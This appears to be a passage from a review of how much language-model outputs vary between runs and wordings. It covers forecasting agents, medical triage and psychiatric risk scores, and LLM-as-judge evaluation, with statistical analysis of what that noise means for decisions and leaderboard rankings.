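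A September 2026 study directly measured how much a forecasting agent's results varied between runs. The agent, described in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), has to calculate a starting probability, using a statistical model where one applies, and then multiply the odds by a number for each relevant piece of news. When forecasting whether Apple shares would close above $300 the same day, it calculated a starting probability of 23.6% from the latest price and the usual size of daily moves. It then lowered the odds because of weak market futures and the shares' repeated failure to hold above $300, and raised them slightly because of strong earnings, which gave a final forecast of 19%.

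The researchers ran the whole procedure five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average standard deviation was 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 10 points for about 95% of the questions. GPT-5.4's figure is nearly twice the 2.2 points by which it varied when predicting the optimism of finance chiefs, but on the Polymarket questions the agent also searched the web and chose its own calculation each time. A standard deviation of 4 points adds about 0.0016 to the expected squared error of a forecast. The actual increase is somewhat larger, because it depends on the square of the standard deviation and a few questions varied much more than the average.

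The agent also described the same piece of news differently from run to run. When Cao and colleagues grouped these descriptions by meaning, the agent had moved the odds in the same direction in 86% of the groups with GPT-5.4 and 88% with GPT-5.4-mini. This resembles a paraphrase test, but the agent wrote the descriptions after doing its own research, so they may differ in evidence as well as wording.

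Other forecasters are noisier. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs, so this drop of 0.010 implies a variance of about 0.011 and a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the first score comes from a single run. It is not clear whether the structured calculation made Cao and colleagues' agent steadier, because the two studies used different models and questions, and Cao and colleagues did not report repeated runs of an ordinary agent.

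Noise this large also makes forecasts incoherent. When GPT-5.1 forecast an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities was typically off from 100% by 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Averaging ten runs removed 76% of the squared error, so most of it came from random variation between runs. In Prophet Arena, where a model forecasts all the outcomes of an event together, the probabilities of competing outcomes nearly always added up to about 100%. A model's forecasts can therefore look coherent within one answer but be inconsistent across separate answers.

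For agents that search the web, a paraphrase may also change the evidence they find. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, used the text of each question to search for news. One question asked whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. Without news, a model assumed MATS was an academic programme and correctly answered yes. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered no when given them. A rewording that spelled out the name might have found better articles. The forecasts would then differ because the model had different information, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of wording has to supply the same articles with every wording.

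These newer studies show that current forecasters vary by about 4 to 10 points between runs. None of them paraphrased the forecasting questions themselves, so it is still unclear whether the large wording effects seen in 2023 have disappeared.

### When the noise matters

Noise of 4 points hardly matters to someone who reads many forecasts and cares about average accuracy. The agent's Brier score on Polymarket questions was about 0.12, and removing all of the noise would improve it by little more than 1%. Noise of 10 points adds 0.01 to the Brier score, which is enough to be worth avoiding. That is twice the difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the main Prophet Arena results, where they scored 0.184 and 0.189.

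Noise matters more when a decision depends on one forecast. Suppose a factory books a second supplier if the chance of a strike is above 30%, and its model's forecasts average 28%. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points, a single run exceeds the threshold about 31% of the time. With 10 points, it does so 42% of the time, which makes the factory's decision close to a coin toss even though the average forecast is below the threshold.

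People who follow a forecast over time can also mistake random variation between runs for a real change. If each run has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A rise from 40% on Monday to 46% on Tuesday is therefore unremarkable, and the factory should rerun Monday's question with Monday's information before looking for a cause.

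The Brier score is a poor measure of the harm noise does when events are rare. A model that alternates between 1% and 3% for the same case has a standard deviation of one percentage point, which adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier score. But an insurer that set each premium from a single run of the model would charge some customers three times as much as others for the same risk.

Noise can also change which method wins when researchers compare forecasting methods. Cao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their agent one at a time and tested each version on 37 events. The full agent scored 0.076, and the altered versions scored between 0.081 and 0.082. If every forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points, the average score over 37 events varies by about 0.0036 between runs, and the difference between two versions varies by about 0.005. The reported differences are about that large,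 so a second run could have reversed some of them. Their main comparison, on 562 Polymarket questions, is much less likely to be reversed by noise. The agent beat an ordinary search agent by 0.012, and the same noise would shift the difference between two methods by less than 0.002.

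## Medical triage and clinical risk scores

A triage system decides how urgently each patient needs care. It usually acts on one estimate per patient, so rewording a note can change the care the patient gets.

### When a small shift changes the decision

Suppose a model's probability estimates for equivalent descriptions of a patient follow a bell curve in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the curve is centred on 12%, about two-thirds of the descriptions get an estimate between 8% and 18%.

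In log-odds, the hospital's 10% threshold is −2.20 and the central estimate of 12% is −1.99, so the threshold is 0.21, or 0.41 standard deviations, below the centre. About 34% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the hospital would send this patient home under about a third of the descriptions.

| Centre of the estimates | Descriptions below 10% | Chance that two descriptions lead to different decisions |
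|---|---|---|
| 12% | 34% | 45% |
| 15% | 18% | 29% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Mistakes are most common near the threshold, where each one does the least harm. A 10% threshold makes sense if missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary stay, because the expected harms of the two choices are then equal at 10% (0.10 × 9 = 0.90 × 1). For a patient whose true risk is 12%, the expected harm is 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 if she is sent home and 0.88 if she is kept, so wrongly sending her home adds 0.20. At a true risk of 30%, the same mistake adds 2.0, but it almost never happens.

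Random wording effects of this size therefore do limited harm on average if the estimates centre on the true risk. They are still unfair when patients with the same risk get different care because of how their notes are worded. A doctor's writing style that lowers every estimate is worse, because it puts all of that doctor's patients at a disadvantage.

### Physicians and models on the same cases

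*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that compares how rewording a case affects models and physicians. It records yes-or-no recommendations, not probabilities. Its 1,954 original cases include posts from a medical forum, messages from cancer patients, short clinical descriptions and exam questions. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient's language more emphatic, or making it more hesitant. Only the forum posts and cancer messages received the changes in tone. The originals and rewrites total 6,232 scenarios. The method builds on *The Medium Is the Message*, a 2025 study by some of the same researchers.

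Each scenario came with three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a resource such as a test or referral. Ten physicians gave 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each of these scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority answer for the original version counted as correct. Five models answered each scenario three times, and the researchers used each model's majority answer.

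The table shows accuracy averaged over the three questions. The third column covers only cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. The researchers used this filter so that rewrites that had changed the case would not lower the models' scores. The last column covers the gender changes without the filter.

| | Accuracy on originals | Change, stable cases only | Change after gender edits, all cases |
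|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points | −3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points | −10.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points | −2.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points | −15.0 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points | −3.3 points |

The filter makes the physicians appear more consistent than they were. It keeps only cases in which at least two of the three physicians gave the correct answer for both versions, so their accuracy could not fall much between versions. The filter removed between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the question and the type of rewrite.

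Without it, gender edits lowered the physicians' accuracy by as much as Llama's. Even that drop probably overstates the physicians' sensitivity to the edits, because the physicians who read the original text also set the correct answers. A new panel reading the same text would have matched those answers less often.

The evidence on tone is clearer. Emphatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the forum posts from 89.9% to 79.8% and the physicians' from 88.1% to 83.1%, with no filter applied.

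DeepSeek's results suggest that something besides the changes in gender and tone lowered its accuracy. In judging whether a patient needed a visit, it was 83% accurate on the original cases and 59% to 62% accurate on all four types of rewrite. Removing a patient's gender and adding emphasis are very different changes, so such similar drops may come from something all the rewrites shared, such as GPT-4o's phrasing. The researchers could have tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the cases without changing gender or tone. They also did not report a baseline from retesting the model on unchanged text.

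A small drop in accuracy does not mean that a model rarely changed its answers. If a model with accuracy a changes a random share f of its yes-or-no answers, it loses f × a correct answers and gains f × (1 − a), so its accuracy changes by

−f(2a − 1)

Changing 10% of answers lowers accuracy by 8.4 points for a model that starts at 92%, but by only 4.8 points for one that starts at 74%. MedGemma's drop is therefore small partly because its accuracy was low to begin with, as Gourabathina and colleagues also point out.

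Hesitant language could lead models to recommend either more or less care. One patient blamed stomach pain on a spicy lunch. After the rewrite made the patient sound less sure, all five models recommended a test or another resource that none had recommended before. A cancer patient with pain when swallowing asked whether it was a side effect of treatment. When the rewrite had the patient ask whether it was "likely" a side effect, four models stopped recommending a visit and tests. The physicians' majority recommendation did not change in either case.

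All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current models. The paper also notes that GPT-4o generated the changes in tone, and that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. For example, a physician whose estimate falls from 60% to 52% would still answer "yes".

### Adding details that should not matter

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, collected numerical risk scores for 50 synthetic psychiatric patients. Each patient had 15 relevant features, such as diagnosis, age and hours of sleep. The researchers then added up to 50 further details, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite season and phone. Four models scored each patient's risk of hospitalisation under four versions of the instructions, five times per combination, for a total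 of 44,000 runs.

The researchers averaged the five scores and measured how far this average moved, in either direction, from the average for the original 15 features. As they added more details, the shift grew significantly in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instructions, or in eight under the paper's stricter threshold. GPT-4o mini showed this trend under all four versions of the instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash under only one.

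These p-values do not measure how far a patient's score moved. With 50 patients and ten amounts of added detail in each combination, even a small steady rise can be statistically significant.

Noise also inflates the measured shift, because an absolute difference cannot be negative. If a model's repeated scores have a standard deviation of four points, two averages of five scores will differ by about two points on average, even when the added details have no effect. Noise may also explain why the largest jump came with the first five details. The shift is zero by definition before any details are added, so noise alone would raise it at the first step.

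In individual responses, the models explained their scores by giving weights of −0.2 to liking vegetables, +0.5 to having a driving licence and −0.5 to being bilingual. Such weights were often similar to those for age and sometimes to those for the diagnosis, and their sign could differ between patients. But Panda and colleagues did not check whether the stated weights matched what had influenced the scores.

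The shifts tended to be largest when the instructions asked for formal causal reasoning and smallest when they asked the model to act as a clinical expert. The authors suggest that the formal instructions did worse because they told models to assign a number to every feature. A hospital form that requires a weight for each detail could have the same effect.

Some of the added details may be relevant. Relationship status, exercise and volunteering could reveal something about a psychiatric patient's support at home, unlike eye colour or choice of phone. Because random batches mix both kinds of detail, it is impossible to tell whether a model was using weak evidence or reacting to noise.

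Spelling errors and similar surface faults may matter less. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, and deleted words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. Deleting words, which removes information, reduced performance the most. The tasks were classifying texts and answering questions about medical notes, so the result may not apply to triage.

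### Framing and demographics

Two other studies from 2026 varied the patient's demographics separately from how the case was framed. Both recorded recommendations and other judgments rather than probabilities.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 resulting descriptions with 16 combinations of the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends were said to have played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately.

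Physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable for half of the descriptions. The next table shows how often ChatGPT Health's recommendation for these borderline cases differed from the one it gave without the changes.

| Condition | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Family or friends play down the symptoms | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Obstacle to getting care | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Patient is Black | 9.6% | 7.1% |
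| Patient is a woman | 7.5% | 9.2% |

Only the remark by family or friends had a statistically significant effect. Noise probably explains little of this effect, because recommendations changed only 3.3% of the time without the remark, even though the other conditions varied. Recommendations changed in both directions when the remark was present. At least 11 of these 32 changes were towards more urgent care, because only 21 of all 40 changes were towards less urgent care.

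The remark had no detectable effect on cases that had a single correct answer and needed a doctor within 48 hours. This fits the threshold example, in which a modest shift in an estimate far from the threshold rarely changes the decision.

The study does not rule out racial bias. In those clear cases, the odds of being assigned too little urgency were about twice as high for Black patients, but the interval ranged from half as high to more than seven times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a clinically meaningful effect remains possible.

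Including normal laboratory results changed whether the product showed a safety banner with a crisis line. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and an identified method, the banner appeared in all 16 conditions without laboratory results and in none with normal results. In another case with suicidal thoughts, it appeared more often with results (16 times) than without (seven times). Normal blood tests are little help in judging whether someone needs a crisis line, so this is one of the clearest examples of an irrelevant detail changing what a patient sees.

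The second study, *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing* (Omar, Naffaa and colleagues, 2026), tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 30 referral cases. The researchers reworded each case three times, changed the context in 57 ways and repeated every combination five times. The two studies share an author, Mahmud Omar.

Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect. But when the text described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, up from 4.5%. A dismissive opinion from the referring doctor mainly lowered the urgency that the models assigned, and this effect was consistent across models and rewordings.

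These results seem to conflict with the large effects of gender edits on Qwen and DeepSeek. One possible reason is that Gourabathina and colleagues measured any loss of accuracy, which can occur even if average accuracy is the same for women and men. Most of the models in their benchmark showed no significant gap in accuracy between cases that originally described women and those that described men. MedGemma was the exception, as it judged less accurately whether women needed a visit.

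### Did the answer format cause the missed emergencies?

The most widely reported result from the ChatGPT Health study was that the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a later test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers.

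A peer reviewer objected that real patients do not ask for a single-letter answer, and that a model might hedge or answer differently if it could write freely. The authors replied that they had not tested other prompts, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran the study's 60 original descriptions through six models in four formats. For two of the formats, they rewrote the descriptions as messages from patients. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had altered the content or urgency. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

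| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 | Too little urgency, four emergency descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough was classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A single-letter answer cannot convey such a plan. Across all the free-text answers to patients' messages, 60% made more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have.

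The format did not always shift answers in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, three models chose the letter for emergency care in only 10 of 75 runs of an asthma case, but recommended emergency care in all 75 when they could write freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded more generally that natural conversation improves triage, but the revised version omits that claim.

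The criticism shows that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often models miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models through their programming interfaces, not ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't establish that the service is safe. They also acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

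The criticism does less to weaken the finding about family and friends, because the answer format was the same with and without their remark. The four-letter scale may have turned a small shift into a change of category, but the format alone cannot explain why the remark made such changes more common.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two models on the two emergencies without measurements, under all 16 conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight conditions without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. The researchers ran each condition once, but such a large difference is unlikely to be noise. Framing can therefore affect some models even when the correct answer is the emergency department.

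### Irrelevant detail or weak evidence?

A model may be right to respond to an anxious tone or a colleague's opinion. By Bayes' rule, the right response depends on how much more common the clue is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't.

In the rheumatology study, describing the patient as anxious roughly tripled the odds that a model would attribute the symptoms to a psychological cause. These odds reflect how often models gave that answer, not the probability they assigned to it. If the two explanations are nearly tied, a small shift in the underlying estimate can change many answers. Tripling the estimated odds themselves would be justified only if anxiety were about three times as common among patients whose symptoms have a psychological cause as among the others. This seems doubtful, since people in unexplained pain have reason to be anxious whatever the cause.

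A referring doctor's opinion can be much stronger evidence, depending on what he based it on. Suppose he writes that the woman's chest tightness is "probably muscular". If he pressed on her chest and the pain returned, but left this out of the note, his opinion adds information and should lower the estimate. If he relied only on her normal ECG, which is already in the note, lowering the estimate again would count the same fact twice. The model's estimate can account for this difference only if the note gives his reasons. A relative's reassurance usually deserves less weight, although a relative may have noticed that the patient looks worse than usual.

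Changes in tone are harder to judge, because a patient who writes that something "really" hurts may be in more pain than one who leaves the word out. In the benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues, the hesitant rewrites also changed how strongly the text supported a harmless explanation. One rewrite made the spicy lunch a less certain cause of the stomach pain. Another asked whether the swallowing problem was "likely" a side effect, which made that explanation more prominent. In both cases, the models' answers shifted in the direction the new wording suggested, so any error was in the size of the shift.

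The physicians' majority votes did not change between versions, which is good evidence that these cues should not have decided the recommendation. The cues may still have been somewhat relevant, because yes-or-no votes do not record small changes in judgment. Researchers could test this by asking physicians for probabilities for both versions and comparing their average shift with the model's.

### What to test before using a model for triage

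Safety tests should set different limits for different kinds of change to a case description. Expanding abbreviations or adding a patient's eye colour should leave the estimate unchanged apart from noise. For changes in tone or the addition of a relative's opinion, clinicians can agree on the largest reasonable shift before anyone runs the model. If they decide that such a change should multiply or divide the odds by no more than 1.2, an estimate of 12% may move to between about 10% and 14%, and a move to 18% would fail the test.

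Even a permitted shift can move some patients' estimates across the 10% threshold. The hospital should report the results for borderline patients separately, because an average dominated by clear cases would hide most of the changed decisions. It should also count changes towards more urgent care separately from changes towards less urgent care. Too much urgency leads to unnecessary visits and tests, while too little can delay treatment for a heart attack.

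A model's stated confidence is not a substitute for these tests. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong. Among answers to the same description, confidence did not detectably predict which were right.

Tests for missed emergencies need to cover many different conditions, not only many versions of a few. The 128 correct answers about classic emergencies came from four scenarios. If a model nearly always treats all versions of a scenario alike, those answers provide little more evidence than four successes in four attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 53%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 independent scenarios without a failure.

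If the triage system can ask questions, the test should supply scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. A test that scores only the first message could wrongly record a missed emergency when a model asks for a glucose reading and then sends the patient to the emergency department.

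## What inconsistency means for automated evaluation

In the triage experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two language models assigned urgency levels to free-text advice. Developers often use language models as judges similarly, because a model can grade thousands of answers that would take people weeks to read. The grades help determine which model ranks first on a leaderboard and which answers a new model is trained to prefer.

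### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a task, one or two answers, and a rubric describing a good answer. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses three typical set-ups. In the first, the judge reads a news article and a summary, and returns 0 if the summary is consistent with the article and 1 if it is not. In the second, it rates the summary's coherence from 1 to 5. In the third, it compares two chatbots' answers, writes an explanation, and names the better answer or declares a tie.

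A yes-or-no verdict shows only part of a probability estimate. If a judge accepts an answer in 60% of runs, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the chance of acceptance never changes. The same applies to a preference between two answers, where the estimate is the probability that the first is better. A score is closer to an average. A judge that is equally likely to return 3 or 4 has an expected score of 3.5, which no single run shows. A score of 80 out of 100 also doesn't mean an 80% chance that people would accept the answer, unless somebody has checked that people accept about 80% of answers with that score.

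A judge can also give the probability that an answer is acceptable, which distinguishes close calls from clear ones. The studies below recorded verdicts and scores instead.

### Repeating the same evaluation

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each on identical text, at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

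| Judge | Is the summary consistent? | Which chatbot is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The chatbot comparisons came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Even Qwen3, the most reliable judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two of Qwen3's runs differed, on average, on at least about 26% of comparisons.

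Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off random sampling and concluded that this made the judges less accurate. The evidence for that is thin, because accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher reliability. Four models scored 122 short patient summaries written by medical students, using a rubric with six items such as factual accuracy. Each model scored every summary five times at temperature zero, under four versions of the prompt. The intraclass correlation was never below 0.88.

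The 0.88 figure describes the average of five runs. For a single run, the standard conversion gives 0.88 / (5 − 4 × 0.88), or about 0.59. The figure comes from Mistral 7B, which also had the lowest agreement on exact scores, with a kappa of 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were almost identical across runs, with both coefficients at 0.99 or above. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a systematic scoring bias explains why some models had a high correlation and a low kappa, but a bias that is the same in every run could not make the runs disagree.

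The two studies differ in temperature as well as task, and checking whether a summary names the patient leaves less room for doubt than judging which chatbot is better in general. Newer judges also vary at temperature zero. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three runs on 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions gave an alpha of 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

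Two larger studies used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares a model's answer with a fixed competitor's. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on answers from ten models. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge answers from one pair of models on a later version of the benchmark. Both studies set the temperature to zero.

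| Judge | Study | Outcomes that differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ayyagari | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ayyagari | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ayyagari | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ayyagari | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | Yorke | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | Yorke | 21.2% |

Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many of the comparisons in her test were close. When GPT-4.1's verdict in a separate run was a tie, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when its verdict strongly favored one answer. Gemini's changes were also concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Its verdict stayed the same across ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons, and for the rest, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

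Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning made its verdicts more consistent, but also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke had no human verdicts for comparison, so it is unclear which prompt produced better judgments. The shorter prompt also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

### Swapping the two answers

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Suppose its log-odds for answer A equal the difference in quality plus 1 when A comes first, and the difference in quality minus 1 when A comes second. If A is better by 0.4, the judge gives A an 80% chance of being the better answer when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, so the verdict flips. If A is better by 2, the chances are 95% and 73%, so A wins in both positions. Order therefore changes the verdict only when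 the difference in quality is smaller than the judge's bias.

A verdict that flips when the order of the two answers is swapped should carry little information, and *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this. The study ran four judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict flipped, the one from the first order was right only 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance.

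*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the average bias of each of 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. Bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of 3.8 points, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each had at least 5. Reasoning models and the strongest models generally had less bias than small, cheap ones.

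Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal a judge's bias toward one position. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's test, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries in both orders, Haiku strongly favored the second summary. Order affected its choice in 908 comparisons. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of these and the first summary both times in one.

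The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer who corrects for a preference measured on one task could therefore worsen results on another. Judging every pair in both orders avoids this, because a constant preference for one position then helps each answer equally.

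### Changing the rubric or the scale

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its results more than rerunning the same instructions, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B in the *JudgeSense* experiments. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the rubric's contents replaced the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test, though some of those changes may be resampling noise.

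Yorke separated the effect of changing a prompt from noise by subtracting the average rate at which outcomes changed in reruns of the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 was told to put accuracy first, the share of outcomes that changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns, but the overall score moved by only half a point. This instruction changes the criteria, so some outcomes should change. A sentence saying that the task was coding assistance should have made no difference, and on the coding prompts it had no clear effect beyond noise. On the mathematics prompts, where the sentence was false, the share of outcomes that changed was 5.5 points higher than in reruns.

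The numbers on a scale can influence a judge separately from their meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their descriptions, so the description of the best answer moved from the highest number to the lowest. Across all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the new scores, once converted back, never agreed with the original scores more than two ordinary runs agreed with each other, and they usually agreed less.

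*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models score the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. A judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 should give it about 80 out of 100. The judges came close to this on a set of moral choices, where the average intraclass correlation across the three scales was 0.96. On MT-Bench's open-ended answers, the average was 0.74, and Mistral 7B's correlation was only 0.48. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so random sampling probably caused some of the disagreement.

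The researchers also asked 12 graduate students to score 150 of the items. The models' average scores agreed most closely with the students' on the 0–5 scale (0.85), followed by 0–100 (0.84) and 0–10 (0.81). These differences are small, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did best. The study supports keeping one scale throughout an evaluation more strongly than it supports choosing 0–5.

Checking whether a judge uses its rubric requires changing what the rubric rewards. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. Mistral 7B wrote the reversed rubrics, and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively, so bad reversals may explain some of the unchanged verdicts but are unlikely to explain most of them.

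Language model judges are most consistent when the rubric leaves them little to decide. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave judges the official answers to exam questions and the points for each part. Differences between judges then accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores, and small models graded much like expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. The 0.2% figure also depends on how much the exam answers varied in quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a reliability coefficient of 0.52 that an error-free judge would also have received, because the set of answers largely determined the coefficient.

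### What noise does to a ranking

Unstable verdicts can still produce a stable overall score, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. The net change was seven prompts out of about 500, and the overall score moved by little more than one point out of 100.

One point can still change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. Yorke ran the same evaluation of one model three times and ranked each score against the published scores of 27 other models. The model came 11th, 7th and 11th. In Ayyagari's test, with Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs, but two models further down swapped places in four of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the set of top three models differed between about half of all pairs of runs.

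*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared the variation in a judge's repeated scores with the differences between 39 models on tasks from the German public sector. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 items ten times on each of several measures, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals are narrow compared with the full range of question-answering scores, 0.49 to 0.70, but 39 models spread evenly over that range would be only about 0.006 apart. Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

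### When to trust a gap between two systems

Suppose that a developer compares two systems on the same 200 items, and that the judge's score for a single answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the level in the German benchmark. For n items and a repeat noise of s, the noise in the gap between the two average scores has a standard error of

√(2s² / n) = √(2 × 0.05² / 200) = 0.005

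The 2 is there because both systems' scores are noisy. If repeat noise is the only source of variation, the measured gap will be within about 0.01 of its long-run value 95% of the time (1.96 × 0.005). A gap of 0.02 is therefore very unlikely to disappear if the judge scores the same answers again.

That does not yet show that the higher-scoring system is better, because another 200 items might have suited the other system. Suppose that the true difference between the systems' scores varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error becomes

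√((0.25² + 2 × 0.05²) / 200) = 0.018

and the gap has to exceed 0.036 before the developer can expect it to hold on new items.

| Items | Gap needed to rule out repeat noise | Gap needed to expect the same winner on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

In this example, scoring every answer ten times would lower the 0.036 only to 0.035, while using 1,000 items would lower it to 0.016. Ayyagari found the same pattern on Arena-Hard, where the data could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models with Gemini as the judge. The number would still have been six if Gemini had never changed a verdict.

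The calculation assumes that errors on different items are independent, and it applies only to averages. A developer who uses the judge to approve or reject individual answers gets no benefit from the other 199 items.

### Bias that does not average out

More items and more runs reduce random error, but not errors the judge makes every time. Suppose one of the developer's systems writes longer answers, and the judge adds 0.03 to long answers regardless of quality. The measured gap will be wrong by 0.03 whether the developer uses 200 items or 5,000. The result is more misleading with 5,000 items, because a gap of 0.03 is then far larger than noise could explain.

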